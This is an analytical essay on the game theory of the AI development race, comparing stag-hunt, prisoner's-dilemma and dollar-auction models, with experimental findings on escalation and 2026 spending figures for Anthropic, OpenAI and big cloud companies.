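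One risk is war. A superintelligence that could defeat a nuclear power would have to neutralise that power's nuclear deterrent, so a rival that saw one coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. The leader might avoid an attack if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. It might hide the project, though the project's size would make that difficult. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

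Losing control of an AI system is another danger. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities improved very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. A system that could defeat any army would also do the most damage if people lost control of it.

Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over others. An American project to protect democracy from China might therefore end democracy in America. This danger matters to citizens, but it might not deter the few people who expected to control the system.

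A racer would face these dangers even if its rival had paused, so they lower T as well as P. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and that any non-negligible chance of these disasters is enough to make it one. The second claim is too strong for a state that wants to dominate others, because the formula above requires a higher chance of disaster when W is large. But it is reasonable for the states they describe, which want security rather than conquest and so have little to gain by winning once their rivals have stopped.

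Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are R = 10 for a joint pause, T = 2 for racing alone, P = 1 for a joint race and S = 0 for pausing alone. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will, so a pause could survive even if inspectors missed a good deal. They argue more generally that the required confidence falls as the gap between a joint pause and a joint race widens, which is often but not always true. If P fell to −99 and S to −100, a joint race would be far worse than before, but a state would still have to be more than 11% sure, because pausing alone would have become worse by the same amount. The required confidence falls when the danger makes racing alone less attractive, or when it makes a joint race worse than giving way to a single racer.

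### What if the race has already begun?

Even in a stag hunt, players who expect each other to race will keep racing. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same. This conclusion depends heavily on treating defeat as equal to extinction. If a Chinese superintelligence would on average be less than half as bad as extinction, the United States should hold back even with a 20% chance that China builds one.

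Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that once a race is under way the size of the disaster has no effect on it. In his model, the first developer to deploy takes a prize worth V after an investment of I. Its AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise each side suffers a loss of D. If the loser gets nothing, then:

- deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I
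- waiting while the rival deploys is worth −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out and each developer tries to deploy first whenever πV > I. If I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200, the developers will race for any prize worth more than 12.5, although a developer without rivals would deploy only for a prize worth more than 62.5. Doubling D to 400 raises the second threshold to 112.5 and leaves the first unchanged. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and a worse disaster makes it larger.

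This can be true even if Roussel and colleagues are right about when a joint pause is stable. They compare T with R as well as P with S, while Tan assumes the rival is racing, so compares only P with S. If the chance of disaster in the worked example were 10% whether one developer raced or both did, P would exceed S by 0.36 at any value of C. A large C would still make a joint pause an equilibrium, because it would lower T, but neither developer would gain by stopping while the other was racing.

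The cancellation works only if the second racer adds no risk. If it added a single percentage point, making 11% in total, giving way to a racer would become the better choice once C exceeded about 35. Some people would put C much higher than that, because they think extinction is so much worse than losing a race. The second racer also seems likely to add some risk, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close competitor can push the leader to cut its own precautions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), when the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

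Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the prize would remain. In a stag hunt, he could be right about the immediate effect. An accident might convince both sides that a joint pause would be worth keeping, but each would still want to see the other stop first. What each side does in the meantime matters more than it would in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to racing partly because it makes opponents more likely to race, and in a stag hunt those opponents might otherwise have paused.

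### Disagreement about the size of the risk

So far, both players have agreed on the danger, but in practice each acts on its own estimate, which can be wrong. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues on these grounds that the race will remain a prisoner's dilemma. Countries that overfish or pollute also start in one, but they can all see the damage build up, and they meet often enough to punish one another. Eventually they may prefer restraint if others show it too. By contrast, an AI developer's lead can grow with use, rivals may not see the developer's failures, and the first to finish may end the game. The dilemma holds even if the prize isn't real, as long as the people deciding whether to race believe it is.

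The post allows that the game would move towards a stag hunt if racers came to doubt that they could control what they were building. So its disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is less about how the game works than about whether the players will change their minds. Roussel and colleagues think the players are already doing so. They cite a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause that attracted over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards.

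This shows that concern has spread, but not that C has risen relative to the prize. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise how much they could gain by getting it first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that would raise both W and C, which have opposite effects on the game. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and its allies, but a pause between rivals depends on what both believe.

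One optimistic developer is enough to prevent a pause. In the worked example with C = 4, suppose developer A accepts the original probabilities of disaster, 10% if one developer races and 15% if both do, while B thinks they are 2% and 3%. A's payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but B's are T = 0.90, R = 0.60, P = 0.46 and S = 0.12, so B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, because against a racing B it gets −0.09 by racing and −0.22 by pausing. Both would have been better off with a joint pause, even by B's estimates.

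A pause can fail in the same way when neither developer is an optimist. At C = 4, A should pause only if it is more than 57% sure that B will. Suppose B is as worried as A, but A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is an optimist. A is then 70% sure that B is worried, which would be enough if every worried developer paused. But a worried B might race because it fears that *A* is an optimist. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that a worried B would race, its confidence that B will pause falls to 0.7 × 0.75, or about 53%, and A races. A has to learn that B accepts the danger and that B knows A does too. Better evidence about the danger won't help them much if both already accept it.

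A can't reliably tell whether B is an optimist by asking. If an optimistic B persuaded A to pause, B could race alone and get 0.90 instead of 0.46, so it has reason to sound worried. A can therefore learn more from what B gives up than from its answer.

Developers may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. Tan shows that a developer which thinks its precautions are better than its rival's has an additional reason to finish first, worth D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of disaster. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as the prize is good, and the developer thinks its AI is ten percentage points safer, this is worth as much as the prize. The developers most afraid of disaster may then race the hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified their companies' work. Two rivals can both reason this way, although they can't both be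 the safer one. The argument also applies only while the rival is going to build, because if the rival has stopped, the only risk comes from the developer that continues.

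## How does the dollar auction work, and why do bidders keep raising?

None of the models so far accounts for money already spent. The argument that AI developers have spent too much to quit relies on a different game, the dollar auction. The economist Martin Shubik introduced it as a model of escalation in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971).

In Shubik's version, the prize is a dollar bill and bids rise in steps of 5 cents. The two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar. The blog post *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) describes how Shubik and his colleagues played the game at parties. Shubik recommended playing it with a large crowd "when spirits are high", since the game works only if two people bid before anyone starts to calculate.

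The first bids look like bargains. Someone offers 5 cents for a dollar, and someone else offers 10. The first bidder can now quit and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 and stand to gain 85. The table shows the trailing bidder's choice, in cents, as the price rises.

| Trailing bid | Leading bid | Result of quitting | Result of raising, if the rival then quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | −5 | +85 |
| 50 | 55 | −50 | +40 |
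| 95 | 100 | −95 | −5 |
| 100 | 105 | −100 | −10 |
| 195 | 200 | −195 | −105 |

When the bids reach 50 and 55 cents, the two bidders together owe $1.05 for a dollar, so they are losing money as a pair. Once the leading bid passes a dollar, even the winner loses money. But in every row, the trailing bidder still does 90 cents better by raising and winning than by quitting.

### Two reasons to raise

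A common explanation for the escalation is the sunk-cost fallacy, which means letting money that can't be recovered influence a decision. A bidder at 95 cents commits this fallacy if they raise to avoid wasting the 95 cents, which they owe whether or not they stop.

However, a bidder can also keep raising without making this mistake, by considering only what the next raise costs and what it might win. If they have bid 95 cents and the leader has bid $1, raising to $1.05 adds 10 cents to what they owe and gives them a chance of winning the dollar. The raise is worth making if the leader is more than 10% likely to quit. The same is true at 5 cents and at $50, so a bidder can end up paying far more than a dollar for a dollar through a series of 10-cent gambles, each of which was reasonable when they made it.

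Comparing a loss of 5 cents with a loss of 95 is not the sunk-cost fallacy, because the 95 cents the bidder has already committed counts equally in both results. The table is still misleading, because the figures in its last column hold only if the rival quits.

If bidders commit the fallacy, they should become less likely to quit as their bids rise, but if they look only forward, they should be as likely to quit at $10 as at 10 cents. Reminding bidders that their money is gone might stop those who commit the fallacy from raising, but it wouldn't affect forward-looking bidders, who already ignore that money.

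Breaking a resolution to stop doesn't prove that a bidder is irrational. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) point out in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that someone may decide in advance to drop out at a certain price and then change their mind when bidding reaches it. By then the earlier bids are sunk, and one more small raise could still win.

### The mixed equilibrium

Whether a raise is worthwhile depends on how likely the rival is to quit, and the rival faces the same problem. Ødegaard and Zheng work out what happens if both bidders reason this way. In their solution, a mixed equilibrium, bidders choose at random between moves that are equally good for them.

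Let z be the probability that a trailing bidder quits, and count only money that changes hands from now on. Quitting is then worth 0. The trailing bidder chooses at random only if raising is worth the same as quitting, so raising must be worth 0 too. A bidder who raises adds 10 cents to what they owe. With probability z, the rival quits and the bidder gets a dollar. Otherwise the rival overtakes, and the bidder is trailing again, which is worth 0. In cents, therefore,

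100z + 0 × (1 − z) − 10 = 0, so that z = 0.10.

Each bidder has a 10% chance of quitting whenever they are behind. If the chance were lower, raising would lose money and nobody would do it, and if it were higher, raising would always make money and nobody would quit. In general, for a prize worth v and bid steps of δ, the chance is 2δ/v. *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, a later paper on the same game, proves that this is the only possible value if both bidders follow the same rule at every price and any third bidder stays out.

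Past bids appear nowhere in the calculation. A bidder who owes $3 quits exactly as often as one who owes 5 cents.

This is enough to produce substantial escalation. Once one person has bid 5 cents and another 10, there are nine more raises on average. The winning bid averages 55 cents, and the two bidders together pay an average of $1.05. The winning bid goes above a dollar about 14% of the time.

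Ødegaard and Zheng prove that, over the whole game, rational bidders can't on average pay more than the prize is worth, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. Anyone can break even by not bidding, so rational players would not start a game they expected to lose. The average of $1.05 applies only after someone challenges the opening bid. In the most contested equilibrium for two players, the opener has a 5% chance of going unchallenged and getting the dollar for 5 cents, which brings the overall average down to exactly $1.

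At the other extreme, nobody challenges the opener, because everyone expects a challenge to start a bidding war with nothing to gain on average. The auctioneer then collects only 5 cents. A range of equilibria lies between these extremes, and the players can't tell from the rules which one they are in. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation may be a failure to coordinate on one equilibrium, which would require no psychological explanation.

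They also study a three-bidder version in which everyone pays, not only the top two. With a $1 prize and 5-cent steps, there is an equilibrium in which the bidder in third place keeps trying to catch up until they are 20 cents behind. This leaves all three better off than if the third had dropped out at once. When the third bidder is 15 cents behind, the second stops bidding to let the third try to catch up. If the third then gives up, the auction ends, so the two front-runners spend less on fighting each other.

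### O'Neill's opening bid

The mixed equilibrium has no highest possible bid, because a player can always raise again. The game changes if both players know that the bidding must end somewhere. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) gave two players the same budget and ruled out threats and collusion. He also assumed that a player who would do equally well by bidding or not bidding will not bid. In his solution, the first player makes a single bid, which is 60 cents if each player has $2.50, and the other never bids.

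To see why, we can work backwards from $2.50, which nobody can beat.

- A trailing bidder who already owes $1.55 can go to $2.50 for another 95 cents and win a dollar. One who owes $1.50 would have to pay a full dollar more, and so would not bother.
- This means that a bid of $1.55 wins against any rival who owes $1.50 or less. If the rival made a slightly higher bid, the first bidder would go to $2.50 and win. If the rival went to $2.50 directly, it would cost them at least a dollar.
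- A bidder who owes 60 cents can reach $1.55 for another 95 cents, but one who owes 55 cents would need a full dollar. By the same reasoning, a bid of 60 cents wins against any rival who owes 55 cents or less, and that includes a rival who hasn't bid yet.

The opener therefore bids 60 cents and makes a 40-cent profit. If they opened with less, the rival could bid 60 cents and take the dollar.

The key amounts, $2.50, $1.55 and 60 cents, are 95 cents apart, one step less than the prize. This gives a general formula, which appears in Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*. If the budget is b steps and the prize is s steps, the opening bid in steps is

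[(b − 1) mod (s − 1)] + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. In 5-cent steps, $2.50 is 50 steps and $1 is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves a remainder of 11, and adding 1 makes 12 steps, or 60 cents.

### Why the solution is fragile

The best opening bid depends on a remainder, so a small change in the players' budgets can change it a lot. If each player has $2.85, the opener should bid 95 cents and makes a profit of 5 cents, but if each has $2.90, the opener should bid 5 cents and makes a profit of 95 cents. An opener who thinks both players have $2.90 when they have $2.85 will bid 5 cents and can lose it if the other player replies with 95 cents. Few real bidders know each other's limits this precisely, and a company that can raise more money from investors may not have a fixed limit.

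If bidding has no limit, there is no last bid from which to reason backwards. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) finds that, when players do not choose at random, the unlimited game has only two equilibria that remain sensible at every stage. In each, one player always continues and the other always stops. Nothing determines which player does which, and once both have continued, each can tell that they are in neither equilibrium.

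O'Neill's solution also assumes that both players care only about their own money. Waniek and colleagues study a spiteful player, who also values the other's losses, facing an opponent who expects a purely self-interested rival. Suppose the opener bids 60 cents and the spiteful rival bids 65. The opener, following O'Neill, raises to $1.55, expecting to win. The rival then bids $2.50 and wins, losing $1.50 after collecting the dollar, while the opener loses $1.55. With equal budgets, a strongly spiteful player can almost always force the opponent to spend most of their budget. A player who cares only about hurting the opponent can even make the opponent spend more than the player's own budget, because a rival with less money looks easy to beat.

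Other models produce escalation without spite. In *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, Leininger (1989) first confirmed O'Neill's main result that rational players should not bid against each other when bids rise in fixed steps and budgets are limited. He then analysed a more general game in which rational players can bid against each other. In its escalating equilibria, both players are firm at first and then become conciliatory, until they settle on the same level of commitment. Ødegaard and Zheng explain that Leininger, among other changes, removed the minimum step, which allows two bidders to keep topping each other by smaller and smaller amounts while the price levels off.

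Demange (1992), in *Rational Escalation*, showed that if the players are uncertain about each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. On this account, bidders escalate mainly to find out which of them is stronger, even though the bids are wasteful. A player who could see the other's resources and resolve might give way immediately, but one who can't see them has to learn from how long the other keeps bidding.

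The most serious limitation of O'Neill's solution as a guide to real conflicts is probably that his players already know how a fight would end, so they don't fight. When neither side knows the outcome in advance, bidding may be the only convincing way to show what it would be.

### What people do

Shubik reported that a dollar bill could sell for more than a dollar at his parties. Allan Teger later ran the game in many laboratories and classrooms and described this work in his book *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). Ødegaard and Zheng list Teger's work among the studies that explain escalation by psychological factors.

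In an extreme case that J. Keith Murnighan described in 2002, he auctioned a $20 bill in a class of about 70 executive MBA students, and the bidding reached $2,000. The class had already held one auction, with a winning bid of $54, so experience had not stopped everyone from escalating. But Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, give several reasons to treat the result with caution. The audience was large, the bidders knew one another, and Murnighan raised the step from $1 to $50 as the auction went on. The winner also did not have to pay the full amount, and the bidders may have guessed this.

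Hafenbrädl and Woike removed most of these features. In their first experiment, Swiss students played anonymously at computers in groups of four for a prize of 10 Swiss francs (CHF 10), then worth about $10.50. Each bid had to rise by at least CHF 0.25, and each new bid restarted a timer. Participants had to pass a test of the rules before playing. They could lose real money from their earnings in the session, though everyone kept at least CHF 3.

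The winning bid was above CHF 10 in six of seven groups, and the winners lost an average of CHF 4.64. Executives with at least seven years of professional experience did no better overall. Bidding went above CHF 10 in four of their seven groups, and participants lost an average of CHF 5.07 each.

These results are hard to explain by the mixed equilibrium alone. For a prize of CHF 10 and steps of CHF 0.25, it predicts that a contested auction will go above CHF 10 only about 14% of the time. Seven groups is a small sample, but if each had only a 14% chance, it would be very unlikely for six of them to go above CHF 10. The winners in the student groups also paid nearly CHF 15 on average, while in any equilibrium all the bidders together pay an average of at most CHF 10.

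Hafenbrädl and Woike had other groups play an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays, and those groups bid much less. This shows that charging the loser encourages people to bid, but it doesn't establish that the sunk-cost fallacy is the reason, because both explanations predict it. A trailing bidder in an ordinary auction owes nothing, so they have no sunk cost to worry about. Overtaking also puts their whole new bid at risk, whereas in the dollar auction it risks only an extra two steps.

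The effects of experience say more about what the bidders were thinking:

| What happened before the auction | Groups that went above CHF 10 |
|---|---|
| Students with no preparation | 6 of 7 |
| The same students, playing again | 1 of 7 |
| Students who had played an ordinary auction | 5 of 7 |
| Students who had seen the results of earlier groups | 1 of 7 |
| Students who had set themselves a limit | 5 of 7 |
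| Executives with no preparation | 4 of 7 |
| The same executives, playing again | 3 of 7 |

Students escalated considerably less after playing once or seeing how much earlier players had lost. The executives' bids also fell the second time, although three of their groups still bid too high. Players following the mixed equilibrium would have had no reason to change after one round, so it is more likely that many players had misjudged how long a rival would hold out or how much they themselves would want to win.

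Setting a limit didn't help. Of the 28 students who set one, 24 chose CHF 10 or less, but 11 went past their own limit, and one group reached CHF 111. Hafenbrädl and Woike's explanation is that people planning in a calm, "cold" state can't anticipate how they will feel in the "hot" state of the contest. Forward-looking players could also break their limits, for the reason Ødegaard and Zheng give, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

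A second experiment tested whether people lose money only because they don't see the danger coming. In it, 193 Americans bid online for 50 cents, in steps of 2 to 10 cents. They knew their opponent was a computer, which was programmed to behave like earlier participants. Players who had no preparation still bid up to 64.6 cents on average. Others were first asked what they would do if they had bid 48 cents and the computer had bid 50. This was no more effective than having players set a limit beforehand, and 73% of those who set one exceeded it.

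Players who bid more also reported stronger positive feelings, such as excitement and determination. Hafenbrädl and Woike take this as a sign that people get caught up in the desire to win. This is only a correlation, and players described their feelings after the auction, but it suggests a motive other than the sunk-cost fallacy or a forward-looking calculation about the next 10 cents. To separate the three, researchers would have to look at each decision to raise or quit. If players became less likely to quit as bids rose, that would point to sunk costs or a growing desire to win, while a constant rate of quitting would favour the forward-looking explanation.

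### How the game differs from a prisoner's dilemma

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the dollar auction has no dominant strategy. A trailing bidder should raise if the rival is about to quit, but should stop at once if the rival will never quit, since every further bid would be wasted.

A player who never bids loses nothing, and one who quits after the first bid loses only 5 cents. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does worst by cooperating while the other defects. O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, traps players only if they are somewhat irrational. This is true of his version, in which budgets are known. It is less clearly true of Demange's, in which rational players may have to escalate to find out who is stronger, though even they would not enter if they expected to lose on average.

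The dollar auction is closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people with $2.50 each must decide in advance whether to stay out or bid to the end. If only one bids, that player gains 95 cents and the other gets nothing. If both bid, one pays $2.50 for the dollar and the other pays $2.45 for nothing, an average loss of almost $2. Each player does best to bid if the other stays out, and to stay out if the other will bid to the end. As in chicken, each therefore wants to convince the other that they will never give way.

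An agreement to stay out is not an equilibrium, because if one player will never bid, the other can get the dollar with a single small bid. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) makes this point against several earlier papers, including Shubik's and O'Neill's. Two people who could make a binding deal would do better to let one of them bid 5 cents and share the 95-cent profit.

The bidders could also make a deal after the bidding has started. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader can expect to gain 10 cents from that point on and the trailing bidder nothing, whatever they have already spent. If the leader paid the trailing bidder 45 cents to quit, each would be 45 cents better off than if they had kept bidding.

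## Does spending on AI follow the dollar auction?

AI developers and their backers pay for chips and data centres whether or not they win. The dollar-auction argument also depends on two assumptions, that most of the prize will go to whoever finishes first and that one more round of spending always looks small beside what a company has already spent. If both hold, a developer that falls behind will spend more rather than quit, for the same reason that a bidder who has offered 95 cents goes to $1.05.

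Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The same four companies spent over $1.1 trillion between 2023 and June 2026, according to 许, in *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念*. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The third quarter therefore added almost a fifth to everything the four had spent since the start of 2023, which is too much to call a small extra round. A company that looks only forward would also ignore past spending when deciding whether to spend more. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, or about $55 billion a quarter. If winning were worth $1 trillion to Amazon, another quarter's spending would pay for itself if it raised the company's chance of winning by 5.5 percentage points, whether Amazon had already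 spent $10 billion or $500 billion.

Past spending can't be what keeps Anthropic in the race either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for its share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of them, even if it never uses the capacity.

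AI developers are in one respect more committed than the bidders in Shubik's dollar auction. A bidder owes only their latest bid, but Anthropic already owes money for future rounds. It would still owe that money if it stopped, which makes the next training run look cheaper.

### Second place is worth something

Unlike the loser of a dollar auction, who gets nothing, the runner-up in AI earns revenue from customers, even if it loses money overall. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI, which Anthropic overtook in sales during the year, had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to reports cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the *Financial Times*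 put OpenAI's loss at $13.5 billion.

If the second-highest bidder in the dollar auction received 50 cents, winning would be worth only 50 cents more than losing. A trailing bidder should then make a 10-cent raise only if the rival were more than 20% likely to quit, instead of 10%. In the mixed equilibrium, the bidding would continue for another four raises on average, instead of nine.

This assumes that a bidder who quits keeps the 50 cents. A developer that stopped training new models would keep its revenue only if its customers stayed. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, argues that many would stay, because switching is costly for businesses that have built a model into their software. But Anthropic's rise past OpenAI, helped by its popular coding tool, suggests that new business can still move quickly. A developer that paused alone might therefore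 lose a lot of income, whereas in a joint pause no rival would have a better model to offer.

Some of Anthropic's rivals also own part of it. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explained. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, each held shares in it worth over $100 billion. If Anthropic won, they would lose the race but still collect some of the prize, unlike a losing bidder in Shubik's game.

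### Data centres can earn money during a pause

A bid in the dollar auction buys only a chance of winning the dollar, whereas a data centre can also run existing models for customers, even during a pause in training. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion it has committed to pay over the next 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised another $107.3 billion from investors, so it could probably afford to stop training for a year. A much longer pause would be harder, because the rest of its commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at the present rate.

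The companies that rent out data centres also have some protection. In mid-2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly had nearly $1.7 trillion in signed cloud contracts still to fulfil. But their customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so a long pause in training would put some of those orders in doubt.

Being able to reuse a data centre lowers the cost of racing as well as the cost of pausing. If bidders in the dollar auction got back half of every raise, a 10-cent raise would cost them 5 cents, and a trailing bidder in the mixed equilibrium would quit only 5% of the time. Reuse is a good answer to the claim that developers have sunk too much money to pause, but it doesn't give developers a reason to want a pause.

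### Chips lose value, and so do bids

People disagree about how long the investment lasts. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* claims that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while the companies that own them spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. It estimates that running a model on Nvidia's H100 chip costs about five times as much per unit of text as on the GB200, which came out two years later. The investor Michael Burry expects the largest technology companies to understate this cost by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

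However, Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google kept its P100 chips in service until nine years after their launch, and that one research cluster had to replace fewer than 1% of its newer chips a year. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was scarce. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, took his remark as evidence that AI hardware is less perishable than many investors assume.

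Both sides could be right, since a chip may remain useful for serving customers long after it is no longer competitive for training the most advanced models. Zeoli himself thinks a chip earns most of its money early in its life. The comparison with the dollar auction depends mainly on how soon a developer has to buy new chips to keep its place.

If every bid in Shubik's dollar auction lost a third of its value each year, bidders would have to keep paying even when no rival raised. Staying in would cost more than it does in the actual game, where a bid of 95 cents stays at 95 cents. Much of what an AI developer invests similarly soon stops helping it to win, which undermines the claim that it has invested too much to quit. This loss of value also means that a company that stops buying chips while its rivals continue will fall behind, but companies that stop together can keep their positions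 and save the money.

### More bidders, and backers who can leave

Only two people pay in Shubik's game, but AI has more than two serious bidders, and all of them pay. In 2024 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital thought the race had narrowed to five "finalists", but its *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025) described a new group of competitors that included China's DeepSeek. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Капитальные затраты гиперскейлеров уже в следующем году превысят $1,5 трлн* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reported that SpaceX, which is not one of the nine, plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027.

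Extra bidders make it harder for the two leaders to stop. If the leaders agree to stop at 85 and 80 cents, a newcomer can bid 90 cents and make a profit of 10. Once bids pass a dollar, a newcomer has nothing to gain, so heavy spending eventually protects the leaders from new bidders. It protects leading AI developers less, because a latecomer can buy better chips for the same money and can train its own model on the leaders' outputs. A pause would have to include anyone who could catch up while it lasted.

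Shubik's guests also bid their own money, whereas AI developers depend on investors who can refuse to fund another round. Some investors are already uneasy. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, $14 billion more than their operations brought in. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reported that this had not happened since 2011. In a November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Investors still put over $107 billion into Anthropic that same month, despite what WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI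 giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) called growing concern about a bubble.

If investors withdrew from every developer at once, spending would fall without any agreement. But investors would probably abandon the weakest developer first, and that prospect gives the others a reason to keep spending. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Rivals might take these figures as a sign that OpenAI will have to give way, even though it expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

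### A prize of unknown size

Bidders in the dollar auction know that the prize is worth a dollar, but nobody knows what winning the AI race is worth. Some forecasts suggest that spending on AI already exceeds it. InfoCom's *Η Gartner προειδοποιεί για χάσμα μεταξύ επενδύσεων και εσόδων στις υποδομές AI* (2026) reports that the consultancy Gartner estimates the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in total revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but that those data centres will bring in $3.6 trillion at most.

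This is a forecast about a fast-changing industry, and Gartner allows that the owners might reach a 12% return by the end of 2032. Investors' estimates are also unsteady. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026. Such uncertainty can prolong the bidding, because the companies that most overestimate the prize have the most reason to stay in.

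The prize could also turn out to be a disaster. A bidder who quits a dollar auction loses only their bid, but a developer that quits the race can still suffer if its rival's AI escapes human control. Suppose there is a 10% chance that claiming the dollar causes a disaster, so that nobody gets the dollar and each bidder loses $5. On average, the winner then gains 40 cents and the loser loses 50, not counting their bids. Winning is still worth 90 cents more than losing, so a trailing bidder should raise if the rival is more than about 11% likely to quit, which is almost the same threshold as before. Yet the danger greatly increases what the bidders could gain by stopping together, because the prize now loses them a combined 10 cents on average and they would do better if nobody claimed it.

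### Stopping at 85 and 80 cents

Suppose the bids stand at 85 and 80 cents in the game without the disaster. The bidders already owe $1.65 between them for a dollar. In the mixed equilibrium, continuing is worth 10 cents to the leader and nothing to the trailing bidder, so on average they will spend another 90 cents outbidding each other. If they could stop and divide the dollar, both would gain from any split that gave the leader more than 10 cents and the trailing bidder something. The table compares the results in cents, including what they have already bid.

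| What happens next | Leader | Trailing bidder | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep bidding (average result) | −75 | −80 | −155 |
| They stop, and the leader keeps 55 cents and pays 45 | −30 | −35 | −65 |
| They stop, and the leader keeps the whole dollar | +15 | −80 | −65 |

Both bidders still lose money under the 55–45 split, but less than if they kept bidding. So the dollar auction gives rivals a motive to stop together, however much they have spent. People who use the auction to argue that developers can't pause have shown only why a developer wouldn't stop alone. Anthropic seems to see its own position similarly, since on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will not pace development by itself and wants the whole industry to do so.

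The bidders still have to agree on a split. The leader's share could be anything between 10 cents and a dollar, and each bidder can hold out for more while the bidding continues. When the bids are 85 and 80 cents, dividing the prize in proportion to spending gives almost equal shares. AI developers have no such obvious way to divide the prize. Anthropic earned about 63% of its combined revenue with OpenAI in the third quarter, so it might want to divide the prize by sales. OpenAI, which is burning far more cash, might prefer to divide it by spending.

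Companies can at least divide profits through shares. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so they will benefit from its success without relying on a promise it makes after it has won. The United States and China can't divide a military advantage this way, since it is worth having partly because the other side lacks it.

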